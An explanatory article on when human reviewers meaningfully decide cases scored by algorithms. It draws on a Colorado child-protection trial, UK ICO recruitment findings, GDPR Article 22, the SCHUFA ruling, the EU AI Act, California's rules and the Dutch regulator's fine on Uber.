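# Human oversight of AI-assisted decisions: whether reviewers can ignore, override or be pressed by model scores

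## How a score enters a decision about a person

In human oversight of AI-assisted decisions, a model assesses a person's case and an employee then decides it. Employers use this arrangement to choose whom to interview, police forces to decide which suspects to charge, employment offices to decide how much help a jobseeker gets, and child protection agencies to decide which families to visit. The model can be a large neural network or a short list of weighted rules, and the employee may never know which. The employee sees a score, which is a number, rank, colour band or recommendation that the model attaches to the case. The reviewer is the employee who sees the case and must decide it, or approve or change what the model suggests.

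Such systems are now fairly common in offices. In *Bureaucratic Silences*, Das, Tessono and colleagues (2026) examined all 409 entries in the register of AI systems that the Canadian government published in November 2025, and found that about 86% were intended for government staff. Many entries are chatbots or tools for translation and summary, which don't score people. But a large group helps staff decide which cases to take first, and others flag travellers or security concerns.

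### From a phone call to a decision

*Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) reports a randomised trial run at one agency in Colorado between November 2020 and March 2022, which makes the agency's path from data to decision unusually well documented. Someone, usually a teacher, police officer or doctor with a legal duty to report, phones a hotline about a child, and a hotline worker writes down the allegation. The next weekday morning, a team of about five social workers discusses the report and decides whether to send an investigator to the family. Teams send one in roughly 30% of cases, and the other families often never learn that anyone reported them.

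The score enters the decision during that meeting. The model calculates it from several hundred facts about the household, most importantly its members' earlier contacts with child protection, and leaves out race, ethnicity and disability. Its developers fitted a logistic regression (a formula that turns weighted facts into a probability) to about 500,000 reports on children from 2010 to 2014. The formula estimates how likely the agency is to remove the child from home within two years. The developers chose removal because it is one of the firmer signs of serious concern in an agency's own files, but it is only a proxy for the harm the agency wants to prevent, since removal is an action the agency itself takes.

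Given one randomly chosen child whom the agency later removed and one whom it did not, the model gives the removed child the higher score about 76% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing.

The software then turns the probability into a score from 1 to 20. A score of 1 stands for a chance of removal below 0.5%, and a 20 for 48%. The scale is far from even, so a 15, which looks three quarters of the way to the worst case, stands for a chance of only 14%. The screen shows a score for each child, with the highest in the household most prominent and the probability in a bottom corner. It gives no reasons for the scores. The social workers knew that the scale was uneven, but as far as Grimon and Mills could tell, they used only the 1–20 number in their discussions.

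Typically the supervisor opens the score after someone has read the whole allegation aloud, and the team then talks until it agrees. Consulting the score is optional, but according to the discussion notes, teams did so in at least 73% of the cases where they could. The team's discretion begins after other people have chosen which outcome to predict, which records to use, how to divide the scale, which number to enlarge and when to reveal it. Those choices are made before a family's report arrives.

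### Four uses of a score

Organisations use scores to sort a queue, recommend an outcome, set a default, or trigger an outcome without human involvement. A practical way to tell these uses apart is to ask what happens to the case if the reviewer does nothing.

A score can be used to sort a queue of cases, with the highest scores first. This is a mild use if the reviewer reaches the end of the queue, but often the reviewer does not. A 2026 report on recruitment by the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, describes a typical hiring process in its chapter of use cases, *Understanding how meaningful human involvement applies*. A tool ranks the candidates and managers interview those at the top. A manager then rejects the rest by hand without having considered every application, so candidates near the bottom are in effect rejected because of their rank.

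A recommendation also leaves the decision to a person, but it proposes an answer. In 2017 Durham Constabulary in England introduced a tool that classed suspects as at low, moderate or high risk of reoffending, to help officers choose between custody and a rehabilitation programme. Officers still made the choice, and they frequently followed the tool, according to *TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025), a review of human oversight by the European Data Protection Supervisor, the data protection authority for the EU's own institutions. The Colorado score is loosely a recommendation too, because a 19 on a scale of danger favours one decision even though the score proposes no action.

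A default outcome takes effect unless the reviewer steps in. The EDPS also describes a system of this kind that Poland's employment services used from 2014 to 2019. An algorithm placed each jobseeker in one of three categories, which determined how much support the person got. Advisers had the authority to change the category, but it stayed in force if they were too busy to review it.

When a score acts as a trigger, the case is treated differently depending on which side of a cut-off value the score falls, and no reviewer is needed. In the ICO's *Here's what jobseekers need to know about automated recruitment decisions* (2026), Declan McDowell-Naylor, an AI specialist at the regulator, tells applicants that a score below the cut-off may end an application before any recruiter can look at it. It is unclear how common this is. The ICO's *Meaningful human involvement*, another chapter of the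 recruitment report, cites a survey of 1,000 UK personnel and recruitment professionals in which 37% automated rejections entirely, but a company that sells background checks ran the survey.

Triggers of this kind differ from the fixed yes-or-no questions that many employers put at the start of a form, such as whether the applicant has the right to work in the country. Recruiters call these "kill questions". The ICO's *Key findings* treat them as enforcing a static rule, because the software does not evaluate the applicant. To produce a fit score, the software judges the applicant's abilities or personality.

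One system can use a score in several ways. In the hiring process above, a fit score below the pass mark triggers a rejection email, and scores above it determine the order of the queue. Only candidates who reach a face-to-face interview are judged on something else. Outsiders may be unable to tell which use applies. Canada's border agency runs a name-matching tool that draws on 28 banks of personal data, more than any other system in the register, and produces ranked matches and security flags. Das and colleagues could not tell from the register whether officers must act on a flag or may treat it as a hint.

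### Why there is a person after the model

The most obvious reason to have a person review a score is that the score may be wrong. In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, Green (2021) points to notably high error rates in systems for criminal justice, education, policing and welfare, and describes the reviewer's intended role as quality control.

A model can work as its designers intended and still lack the fact that decides the case. The Colorado model, for example, never receives the allegation that prompted the phone call. A child with no history and a clear allegation of sexual abuse may well get a low score, even though state law requires an investigation. A child with a long history will probably get a high score, even if what the caller describes is not legally abuse or neglect. The agency trained its workers on examples like these before the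 trial began.

Organisations also want someone to be accountable for the outcome. A person who loses a benefit or a job can, at least in principle, ask a reviewer for reasons and contest the decision. Green notes that people subject to automated decisions often get neither notice nor a real chance to challenge them. The law in many places also favours human review. Green collected 41 policy documents on human oversight of government algorithms, 23 of which were proposed or enacted legislation. European data protection law restricts significant decisions based on automated processing alone, so having a reviewer can change which rules apply.

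Showing a model's score to the people making a decision sometimes improves outcomes, as hoped. In the Colorado trial, which covered 4,681 children, those whose teams could see the score had 21% fewer hospital admissions for injury than those whose teams could not, while the overall number of investigations stayed about the same. A broader index of harm fell by 0.05 standard deviations, which was only just statistically significant (p = 0.046). For legal and practical reasons, Grimon and Mills had no group in which the model decided alone, so the experiment itself compares teams that could see the score with teams that could not.

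But those teams had conditions that many reviewers lack: a discussion among several people, the full allegation in front of them, and no penalty for setting the score aside. Without such conditions, having a person involved gives little assurance that the person makes the decision. During 2025 the ICO contacted 37 employers that it thought likely to use automated recruitment tools. Most believed that their tools only supported human decisions, but the ICO's *Introduction* to its findings reports that 16 of them were probably letting the tools decide. The employers were not a random sample, and *Recruitment rewired*, the ICO's summary of the exercise, stresses that the evidence came from voluntary conversations rather than an audit. The 16 in 37 is therefore not an estimate for employers in general, though it does show how easily an organisation can misjudge its own process.

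In an anonymised case from the same work, a recruiting manager has a dashboard that shows each candidate's answers and a red, amber or green score. The manager has been trained to review all of the scores, but in practice reads the greens, may review some ambers, and glances at the reds before rejecting them. The ICO regards the rejections of the red candidates as solely automated, even though the manager clicked the button.

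Even people who look closely at a case tend to follow automated output into mistakes they would otherwise have avoided, which psychologists call automation bias. A high rate of agreement is also, by itself, little evidence of how carefully people check the output. The EDPS reports that an external audit of VioGén, a Spanish system that assesses the risk of domestic violence, found that police officers followed its recommendations in 95% of cases. Officers could have reached that rate by checking every case, if the tool was excellent, or by checking none.

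Human review can weaken accountability if the reviewer adds no check on the model. Green argues that it gives agencies false confidence in a faulty model and lets agencies and vendors blame front-line staff for its errors. His argument applies most strongly where reviewers can do little more than sign off on decisions. He would require agencies to justify the use of a model publicly, with evidence that the proposed oversight works, before they adopt it.

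### An invented hiring round

Real cases rarely come with complete numbers, so this example uses an invented employer that receives 1,000 applications. That is a modest number, since one company in the ICO's findings gets around 10,000 for 100 roles. A close reading of the applications would show that 200 of the 1,000 applicants meet the employer's standard. A model scores everyone, and a dashboard shows the hiring manager the results in three colours.

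| Band | Applications | Suitable on a close reading | Share suitable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Green | 250 | 130 | 52% |
| Amber | 250 | 45 | 18% |
| Red | 500 | 25 | 5% |
| All | 1,000 | 200 | 20% |

The model is clearly useful, since a green applicant is about ten times as likely to be suitable as a red one. It is also wrong about many applicants, as 120 of the greens would fail a close reading and 25 of the reds would pass. A real employer would not have the last two columns, because filling them in would require a close reading of all 1,000 applications.

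The same three colours can serve any of the four uses. The manager may start with the green applicants and work down until the interview slots run out. The dashboard may show "invite" or "reject" beside each name and wait for the manager to click. It may send rejections to the red applicants on Friday evening, except to anyone the manager has moved up, or send them as soon as the model finishes scoring. The same manager could be formally responsible for hiring in all four cases, but the outcome for the 25 suitable applicants in the red band would differ.

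### What an arrangement has to settle

The EDPS, drawing on work by Sterz and colleagues, lists four conditions for effective oversight: the system lets the reviewer intervene, and the reviewer has the relevant information, the freedom to override, and intentions that fit the role. These conditions are sensible, but they mostly describe a reviewer who has already opened the case. The manager with the red, amber and green dashboard had the candidates' answers and the right training, but still only glanced at the candidates marked red. Any oversight arrangement therefore has to answer a slightly longer list of questions, starting with what happens before the reviewer opens a case.

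- Who sees which cases? The answer may differ within one hiring round, with a full reading for some applicants and a click for others.
- In what order? This covers the order of the cases and also the moment at which the score appears. The Colorado teams heard the allegation first. A manager who opens a dashboard sees the colour before anything else.
- With what information? The reviewer needs the underlying case, and also needs to know what the score predicts, what a given value means as a probability, and which facts the model never received.
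- With what power to depart from the score? A reviewer may be free to change the outcome alone, may need a supervisor's signature, or may have a screen with no way of doing it.
- At what cost to themselves? Disagreement can take extra time or paperwork, and it can bring trouble later if the model turns out to have been right.
- With what record? The Colorado notes let researchers count how often teams had consulted the score. The Canadian register, for the border agency's name-matching tool, contains almost nothing about how officers review what it flags.

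## When a human reviewer counts as taking the decision

A hiring manager who clicks "reject" may not legally have taken the decision. Under data protection law, the question is whether the individual decision was solely automated, meaning that nobody was meaningfully involved in taking it. A separate question, under the EU AI Act, is whether the people who oversee the system have the knowledge and the means to step in.

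Whether a decision is solely automated and whether a tool has adequate oversight are separate questions, and the answers can differ for the same dashboard. The manager who only glanced at the candidates marked red had the right training, and a working override button might have made the oversight adequate on paper, but the rejections were still solely automated. If a caseworker at a benefits office studies each file carefully, using a tool that came with no explanation of its limits, the decisions are human but the tool's oversight is still deficient.

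Human involvement is meaningful when the reviewer examines the case before the decision takes effect and has the authority, competence and information to change it. This definition summarizes the tests that regulators have published. No statute uses this exact wording, and the laws differ on which parts of it they require.

### Solely automated decisions under the GDPR

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law since 2018, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, a law authorises it and provides safeguards, or the person has explicitly consented. An organisation that relies on the contract or consent exception must still let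 the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

An employee can therefore take a decision outside Article 22 only by examining the case before the decision is made. A review that follows a complaint is a remedy, and the original decision remains automated.

Article 22 covers decisions based "solely" on automated processing, but an organisation cannot avoid it just by putting an employee at the end of the process. Early joint guidelines from regulators rule out "fabricating human involvement" for this purpose and require oversight to be more than "a token gesture". The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and must consider all the relevant data. *Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), a consultation document from the Dutch data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (AP), builds on these guidelines.

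The AP concedes that nobody has yet fully defined "meaningful". Its document is a long set of questions for organisations, which the AP expressly does not want them to treat as a checklist. Several concern what information the reviewer can see. A fraud model may flag a payment that looks very large only because of a misplaced comma, and a model that monitors warehouse staff may mark someone as an underperformer because they were at the dentist that morning. A person would spot either mistake quickly, but only with access to the payment record or the employee's diary. The AP warns that a decision may still count as solely automated if reviewers have no room to judge which facts matter.

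Reviewers also need a general idea of how the model reaches its results, or they would have to redo the whole assessment to judge its output. The AP accepts that one person may not have both kinds of expertise and suggests a team could share the task. It also cites an Austrian ruling that an organisation must train and instruct its reviewers so that they do not adopt a model's results uncritically.

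A reviewer with formal authority also needs a practical way to use it. In one of the AP's examples, a manager receives an automated alert about a poor performer and sees at once that the software has linked it to the wrong employee, but nobody has told the manager how to change the record. Reviewers also need enough time, although the AP sets no minimum because the right amount depends on the decision. It cites research on content moderators at a large social network, who had only a few seconds for each post an algorithm had flagged. The researcher concluded that the moderators could hardly be called decision makers.

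This advice is sensible, but it treats human involvement as a matter of degree, while Article 22 requires a yes-or-no answer. A reviewer with good information, weak training and four minutes per case falls in between, and the AP leaves such cases to be judged in context.

### When the score is already the decision

The Court of Justice of the EU considered whether a company that produces a score can itself be taking the decision in its SCHUFA judgment of 7 December 2023 (case C-634/21). SCHUFA is a German credit agency that calculates how likely people are to repay their debts and sells the scores to banks and other firms. A bank refused someone a loan after receiving a low score. The applicant asked SCHUFA how it had calculated the score, but SCHUFA explained its method only in outline and treated the weight given to each factor as a trade secret. It argued that it only supplied information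 and that the firms receiving it took the decisions.

The Court disagreed, reading "decision" broadly enough to include calculating a probability about a person, which was plainly automated here. The remaining issue was whether the score itself had a significant effect, given that a bank, not SCHUFA, decided whether to lend. According to the German court that had referred the case, the bank almost always refused the loan when the score was low. The Court of Justice held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the recipient "draws strongly" on it when making, carrying out or ending a contract.

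Part of the Court's reasoning was that if only the bank's refusal counted as the decision, the applicant could not get an explanation from either the bank or SCHUFA. The bank could not explain the score because it did not know how SCHUFA had calculated it, and SCHUFA could decline to explain it because it had not refused the loan.

Under the judgment, a company that sells scores may itself be taking automated decisions even when its customers use human reviewers, depending on how strongly those customers rely on the scores. The Court gave no percentage at which reliance becomes strong, so the only benchmark is "almost every instance", which comes from the facts of one case. It is less clear how far the ruling extends to an organisation that runs its own model, because the applicant can then direct every question to one body and the gap that troubled the Court is smaller.

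### The UK's rules since February 2026

The UK kept Article 22 after leaving the EU, with only small changes. Fieldfisher's *Article 22*, a law firm's copy of the UK text, shows one of them, a reference to "domestic law". Parliament then replaced Article 22 with Articles 22A to 22D through section 80 of the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*. The new articles came fully into force on 5 February 2026 and are not retroactive, as Erskine-Fox notes in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*.

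Under Article 22A, a decision is solely automated if "there is no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". Anyone applying this test must consider, among other things, how far the decision rests on profiling, which is the automated evaluation of someone's personal characteristics or behaviour. The *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* does not define "meaningful". But Article 22D lets a government minister make regulations, subject to Parliament's approval, that declare certain kinds of review meaningful or not, so the government could change the standard for a whole class of reviewers without a new Act.

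The consequences of failing the test have also changed. Previously, a solely automated decision with significant effects was unlawful unless an exception applied. Such decisions are now generally lawful if the organisation provides four safeguards under Article 22C: information about the decision, a chance to make representations, human intervention, and a way to contest the outcome. Article 22B keeps tighter limits on decisions that use sensitive data such as health or ethnicity. It also bars solely automated decisions that rely on "recognised legitimate interests", which are purposes that the law approves in advance. Inside Privacy's *UK ICO consults on draft automated decision-making guidance* quotes the ICO's description of the change as one from a prohibition with exceptions to "a right of challenge with safeguards".

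An employer that wrongly believes its managers are making the decisions will therefore not provide the safeguards, and rejected applicants will not learn that they could have asked for a person to look again. Mariano delli Santi's *Briefing* (2025), a paper for MPs from the Open Rights Group, a digital rights organisation, recommended extending the rights in Article 22 to partly automated decisions. That would have protected applicants whether or not the reviewer's work was meaningful, but would also have brought many more decisions under the rules.

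Police forces follow separate but similar rules in sections 50A to 50D of the *Data Protection Act 2018*, which define a solely automated decision in the same way but cover only decisions with adverse effects. A force may withhold the safeguards for certain reasons, such as to avoid prejudicing an investigation, if it reconsiders the decision with meaningful human involvement as soon as reasonably practicable. This later review can replace the safeguards, but the original decision still counts as solely automated.

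The test for the intelligence services is much looser than the "meaningful" involvement test that applies to everyone else. Under the amended rules in the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, their decisions count as entirely automated only if the process gives no human an opportunity to accept, reject or influence the outcome. A decision therefore doesn't count as entirely automated if an officer could have intervened, even if that officer never looked at any cases.

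### The ICO's five criteria

The most detailed official account of that word is in draft guidance from the UK regulator, the ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), published on 31 March 2026. (ADM stands for automated decision-making.) Under the draft, the reviewer should:

- assess the decision at a point where the review can have an actual impact on the outcome
- be able to influence the outcome
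- have the discretion and authority to alter the decision
- have suitable training and qualifications to understand the system's logic, outputs, limitations and risks
- take into account the relevant data and factors behind the decision.

The ICO calls the list non-exhaustive and expects the reviewer to apply it every time they make a decision about a person, so it does not accept spot checks as a form of involvement. If the manager at the invented employer opened every tenth application of the 500 marked red, the 450 rejections left unopened would be solely automated. On average, the manager would also find only two or three of the 25 suitable applicants among the 500. Spot checks may still be a good way to monitor a model.

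The review must also happen before the organisation applies the decision to the person, while the reviewer can still change it. A manager who reviews automatic rejections on Monday morning is too late if they took effect on Friday evening, however carefully the manager reads them. In one of the ICO's examples, a bank's software profiles customers and sets their credit limits in real time, and an employee reviews a case only if the customer challenges the result. The ICO treats this as a decision without meaningful human involvement.

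Entering the data doesn't count as taking the decision if the system then decides. Designing or building the system doesn't count either, because the design stage ends long before the organisation makes a decision about any particular person.

The draft also gives an example that the ICO accepts as meaningful involvement, in which a clocking-in system flags an employee as repeatedly late and a human resources manager reviews the data and issues a warning. The example is slightly incomplete because it leaves open whether the manager asked why the employee was late. The AP's example of the warehouse worker with the dental appointment shows why that might matter. A manager who checks only that the clock recorded the times correctly is reviewing the model's input without adding any information to it.

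The ICO considers heavy profiling harder to review because the reviewer may struggle to explain or challenge a result that combines many inferences. It also says organisations should keep a record of how the reviewer was involved. This requires little evidence, because a log entry with a name and a time would look the same whether the reviewer glanced at the case or read it in full.

The statutory phrase is clear, but the criteria for interpreting it are still provisional. The consultation ran from 31 March to 29 May 2026 (ICO, 2026), and the publication schedule in the ICO's *Technology* gives "Winter 2026" for the final version. The regulator became the Information Commission on 30 September, and its report *AdTech 3.0* (2026) still listed the guidance on automated decisions as forthcoming on 13 November. The Society for Computers & Law's *This week's Tech-law round-up* described it the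 same way on 24 November. The ICO's *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026) explains that the final guidance will inform a statutory code of practice on AI and automated decisions. The ICO's draft *ADM impact assessment* (2026) refers to evidence of inconsistent implementation by organisations.

### Oversight duties under the EU AI Act

The AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems, which include many tools for recruitment, credit scoring, benefits, policing and migration, but it has no rule about who took a particular decision. It divides the work of oversight between the provider, which develops the system, and the deployer, which uses it.

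Article 14 is mostly addressed to the provider, which must design the system so that people can oversee it effectively. The provider can build measures into the product, such as a screen that shows the limits of a score, and can identify other measures for the deployer to carry out. Under Article 14(4), the provider must supply the system in a way that enables the people assigned to oversee it to do five things, as far as is appropriate and proportionate:

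- Understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for anomalies and unexpected performance. For a hiring tool, this could mean knowing that it performs poorly on applicants with career breaks, and being able to notice if the share of red scores suddenly doubles.
- Remain aware of automation bias. The provision singles out systems that give information or recommendations to human decision makers, which describes most scoring tools.
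- Interpret the output correctly, with the help of whatever interpretation tools are available. The uneven Colorado scale is an example of a score that is easy to misread.
- Decide in a particular situation not to use the system, or to disregard, override or reverse its output. This covers ignoring a score, which means deciding without giving it any weight, as well as overriding it, which means deciding against its recommendation after seeing it.
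- Intervene in the system's operation or stop it safely. That power is easiest to picture on a factory floor, but a scoring tool can need it too if a faulty update starts to reject everyone from one university. The person who can suspend the tool will often be someone other than the reviewer of individual cases.

The five points only require a provider to "enable" oversight, so a provider can meet them all with a product whose override function no customer ever uses. The provision on automation bias concerns awareness, and a reviewer may be well aware of the bias and still be influenced by it.

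Article 26 requires the deployer to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them the necessary support. The deployer must also follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system's operation, and keep the automatic logs it controls for at least six months. An employer that buys a well-designed tool but assigns the review to an untrained temp is at fault under Article 26. If the employer trains its staff well but the screen has no way to reject a recommendation, the provider is probably at fault under Article 14. Neither article sets a minimum time per case, but a deployer that allows ten seconds would have trouble arguing that it had provided the necessary support.

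Under Article 25, a deployer can also take on the provider's duties. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) lists the ways this can happen: putting its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifying one, or changing the purpose of another system so that it becomes high-risk. An employer that adapts a general-purpose chatbot to rank applicants could fall under the last of these, and would then be responsible for designing the oversight as well as staffing it.

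None of these duties applies to recruitment tools yet. They were due to apply in August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for recruitment, credit scoring and the other sensitive uses listed in Annex III to the Act, and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. These dates are fixed, whether or not technical standards are ready. The duties have not changed, according to the National Law Review's *EU AI Act Readiness*.

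The Act also exempts high-risk systems already on the market before the relevant date unless their design changes significantly afterwards, according to Legal 500. A private employer could therefore use an unaltered hiring model from 2027 for years without the oversight duties. Public authorities using such systems must comply by 2 August 2030, according to the European Commission. Data protection law has no such gap, so Article 22 will be the main legal check on many scoring systems for some time.

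### Why adding a reviewer does not change the category

Under the part of the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) that deals with Annex III, a provider cannot keep a system out of the high-risk category by promising human review. Classification depends on the purpose for which the provider intends the system, and a reviewer does not change that purpose. For example, a tool for selecting job applicants has the same purpose when a manager approves its list. The Act requires human oversight because a system is high-risk, so if oversight also removed the system from that category, a provider could avoid the requirement by promising to meet it.

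Human involvement has a small indirect role. Article 6(3) allows a provider to exempt a listed system that poses no significant risk, for example because it performs a narrow procedural task, does preparatory work, or improves something a person has already completed. Evidence of what people do can help show that the system's task is that limited. But a system that profiles people can never be exempt, and a model that scores an applicant's abilities or personality almost certainly does profile them. Providers cannot avoid this by splitting a product into harmless-looking modules, because the European Commission would assess the modules together.

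DLA Piper's summary, *EU Commission publishes draft guidelines on high-risk AI*, treats the system's material influence on the decision as the central issue for employment. A system can be high-risk if its output heavily influences which candidates advance, even if a recruiter is formally responsible for the final choice. As in the SCHUFA reasoning, formal responsibility at the last step does not cancel influence at an earlier one. The tests differ, however, because a provider classifies its product by intended use before sale, while a finding of strong reliance depends on what customers later do with the scores.

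The guidelines are not binding, and only the Court of Justice can settle what the Act means. According to SRD Rechtsanwälte's *High-Risk AI under the EU AI Act*, the Commission presented the draft on 19 May 2026 and took comments until 23 June, and there is no formal timetable for adoption. The point about human involvement seems likely to survive because it follows fairly directly from the Act's structure.

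The Act also does not cover some scoring tools. To count as an AI system under the Act, a tool must infer from its input how to generate outputs, and the European Commission notes that not every automated decision system does this. A fixed points table that rejects applicants may therefore fall outside the Act, but Article 22 of the GDPR can still apply because that article covers automated processing of any kind.

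### California's definition

The California Privacy Protection Agency completed rules on automated decision-making technology in September 2025. They cover significant decisions about work, housing, education, lending and healthcare, and businesses already using such technology must comply by 1 January 2027. The rules apply to technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making, meaning that the business uses the output to make a decision without human involvement.

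The rules then define human involvement by three requirements. The person must know how to interpret and use the output, review and analyse it together with any other information relevant to making or changing the decision, and have the authority to make or change the decision based on that analysis.

The Californian definition is close to the ICO's draft, and both require competence, information and authority. The Californian text is shorter and has no separate rule on timing, although someone can hardly "make" a decision that has already taken effect. It also explicitly requires that the reviewer have authority to act on their own analysis. The consequences differ more. In California, a business whose reviewers meet the definition is not using automated decision-making technology for that decision, so the duties to give notice, offer an opt-out and explain the logic do not apply. An earlier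 draft would also have covered technology whose output was a key factor in a human decision, which is close to the SCHUFA test, but the agency dropped that part during 2025.

The state's employment discrimination rules, in force since October 2025, are broader and cover software that merely facilitates a human decision, so one set of Californian rules can cover a hiring tool that another does not. California also has a law on dismissals by AI alone, signed on 30 September 2026. About a year earlier, Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed a bill that would have barred employers from relying solely on automated systems to discipline or dismiss workers. Any rule that uses the word "solely" or "alone" raises the same problem as Article 22 did in Europe, because an employer can ask a manager to confirm each dismissal. The protection then depends on what the manager has to examine before confirming.

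### Three difficult reviewers

The definitions agree on easy cases, such as a caseworker who investigates independently or a company with no reviewers at all. The table gives the likely results for three less clear-cut reviewers, where the definitions diverge. No court has ruled on these exact facts.

| Test | Reads everything, always agrees | Has authority but no underlying data | Designed the model, sees no cases |
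|---|---|---|---|
| EU guidelines on GDPR Article 22 | Probably a human decision, if the reading is real | Probably solely automated | Solely automated |
| ICO draft criteria | Probably a human decision, if the reading is real | Solely automated | Solely automated |
| UK test for intelligence services | Not entirely automated | Not entirely automated | Entirely automated, if nobody else can intervene |
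| Californian privacy rules | Human involvement, if the person analyses the case | No human involvement | No human involvement |
| AI Act Articles 14 and 26 | Duties may be met | Doubtful | Duties not met by design alone |

A reviewer who reads everything and always agrees with the model is the hardest to classify, because the tests concern what reviewers do and can do, and none sets a minimum number of disagreements. If the model is good, a reviewer might find no reason to object in a dozen cases, but perfect agreement becomes suspicious over a longer run. Suppose the invented employer's dashboard recommends inviting all 250 green applicants and rejecting all 500 red ones. A manager who read the applications closely and applied the employer's standard would disagree in 145 of those 750 cases, because 120 of the greens are unsuitable and 25 of the reds are suitable. A manager who agreed every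 time either didn't apply the standard or let the colour outweigh it. Failing to apply the standard looks like a token gesture. Letting the colour outweigh it is harder to classify, because the manager did consider the data, and existing guidance gives no clear answer.

A reviewer who sees only "high risk, 0.82" and two buttons has the authority to change the outcome but no basis for doing so. This review fails the ICO's requirement to consider the relevant data and the Californian requirement to analyse relevant information. It passes the intelligence services test, which requires only the opportunity to reject. The result under the AI Act is less certain. Article 14(4) does not expressly give the reviewer access to the case file, but it is difficult to see how anyone could interpret a score correctly or know when to override it without some of the facts.

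A reviewer who lacks the model's input data can rely on other evidence. A panel that interviews each applicant at length, for example, may have better evidence than the hundreds of variables behind a score. The AP lets reviewers decide whether to use the same data as the model or bring in other facts. A reviewer who has neither does not count as taking the decision.

The ICO does not count designing a model as taking the decision, because the designer cannot respond to anything particular about the person being assessed, although the designer has probably influenced the outcomes as a group more than anyone else. Fixed rules, such as recruiters' kill questions, are different. In the ICO's example, a shop decides in advance which payment cards to accept, and the software only applies that choice.

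A pass mark combines a fixed rule with an evaluation. An employer that rejects every applicant who scores below 60 has chosen the threshold, but the model's evaluation determines who falls below it. If nobody examines those applicants before the rejections go out, the decision is solely automated.

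## What happens to people with low scores

An organisation that scores people usually pays the least attention to those with the lowest scores. Automatic filtering means removing a case because of its score without anyone examining it. The filtering is formal if a rule requires it, such as when software rejects every applicant below a pass mark of 60. It is de facto if there is no such rule but reviewers never reach the case, or dismiss it after a glance at the colour of its score. Someone has to choose a formal cut-off, so the organisation normally knows where it is. A de facto cut-off can arise without any decision, because reviewers don't have time for every case, and it moves up or down with the workload.

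A low score isn't always bad for the person who gets it. A family with a low risk score is less likely to receive a visit from child protection, though a score that is wrongly low harms a child who needed the visit. In hiring and platform work, a person with a low score can miss out on a job or lose income.

### Formal filtering at Uber

In August 2026 the AP, the Dutch regulator, fined Uber €824,990,000, mainly because software had deactivated drivers' accounts with no human involved. It was the second-largest fine so far under the GDPR, after Ireland's €1.2 billion fine on Meta, according to Sterling's Reuters report, *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*.

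Uber temporarily suspended drivers suspected of fraud. Its systems might conclude, for example, that a driver had taken an unnecessary detour to raise the fare or had accepted a trip without intending to complete it. Low customer ratings also led to temporary deactivation, and to permanent deactivation if the ratings stayed low, according to the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*, an official summary of the decision. A rating cut-off needs little more than an average and a threshold, but the fraud flag was an inference about the driver's intent. A person who looked into a flagged detour might have found an innocent explanation, such as a closed road.

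A driver without an account can't take rides through Uber or earn money from it. Stanciuc (2026) explains in *Uber is fined 825 million euros over automated driver suspensions* that the AP treated a suspension as a significant effect, and more than a change in account status, because of this loss of work.

The case began in 2020, when the Ligue des droits de l'Homme, a French human rights organisation, complained to the French regulator, the CNIL, on behalf of 171 drivers. The AP took it over because Uber's European headquarters are in the Netherlands. It examined incidents from 2018 to 2022 and found that Uber had made solely automated decisions with significant effects and had not told drivers enough about them. The CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026) attributes the first finding to the "complete absence of human intervention", so the AP apparently did not have to judge whether a hurried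 review would have been enough.

Uber has appealed, and no court has given a final ruling. The main factual dispute is whether Uber automated permanent deactivations, which it says it never did. It also says that suspensions for suspected fraud were usually brief and that drivers could dispute them. But a later review doesn't change whether the original decision was automated. If the AP is right about how the suspensions worked, their brevity matters more to how much harm they did than to whether Uber broke the law.

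Uber also calls the fine disproportionate because the practice affected few drivers. Sterling reports that, by Uber's count, 126 drivers in Europe were deactivated for low ratings in 2021. That figure covers one of the five years and leaves out suspensions for suspected fraud, so it doesn't show how many drivers lost income. The AP calculated the fine as a fraction of Uber's turnover in 2025. Uber has since stopped the violations, according to the European Data Protection Board.

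The drivers at least knew something had happened, because their accounts stopped working. De facto filtering is much harder to notice, since a rejected applicant may get the same email whether or not a manager read the application.

### De facto filtering by hiring managers

The ICO's March 2026 recruitment report describes how de facto filtering develops. Many of the employers it covers used tools that produced a fit score. A recruiter weights traits that suit the role, such as adaptability, and the software calculates a score from each candidate's written answers or skills tests. Employers generally told the ICO that managers had to review these scores, usually on a dashboard, and then pick candidates for the next stage by hand.

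The ICO frequently saw evidence that managers were unlikely to look at the scores or answers of low-scoring candidates. Employers could not consistently show how they kept managers from relying too heavily on the scores when a vacancy attracted many applications. In the red, amber and green case, the same manager therefore makes real decisions about candidates rated green but accepts the red ratings without reviewing them.

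The number of applications explains part of this, and the ICO accepts that employers use these tools to save labour. But the manager is also looking for people to hire, and in the invented hiring round about half of the green applicants are suitable, compared with one in 20 of the reds. It makes sense to start with the greens, and there is little reason to go on once they have filled the interview slots. The manager may also have to defend the shortlist to colleagues who will meet the people on it, but is unlikely to be asked about the other applicants.

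The ICO says employers must either make sure that someone is meaningfully involved in the decision about every candidate, including low scorers, or accept that the decisions are solely automated and provide the legal safeguards. In its example of meaningful involvement, a recruiter reviews every candidate's score, profile and answers, with access to their CVs, before deciding.

If a close reading takes six minutes, the invented employer would need 100 hours to review everyone, including 50 for the red applications. The safeguards would probably take much less time. If 50 of the 500 red applicants asked for a human review, the readings would take five hours. But those 50 would be the ones confident enough to object, and unsuitable applicants may be as confident as suitable ones.

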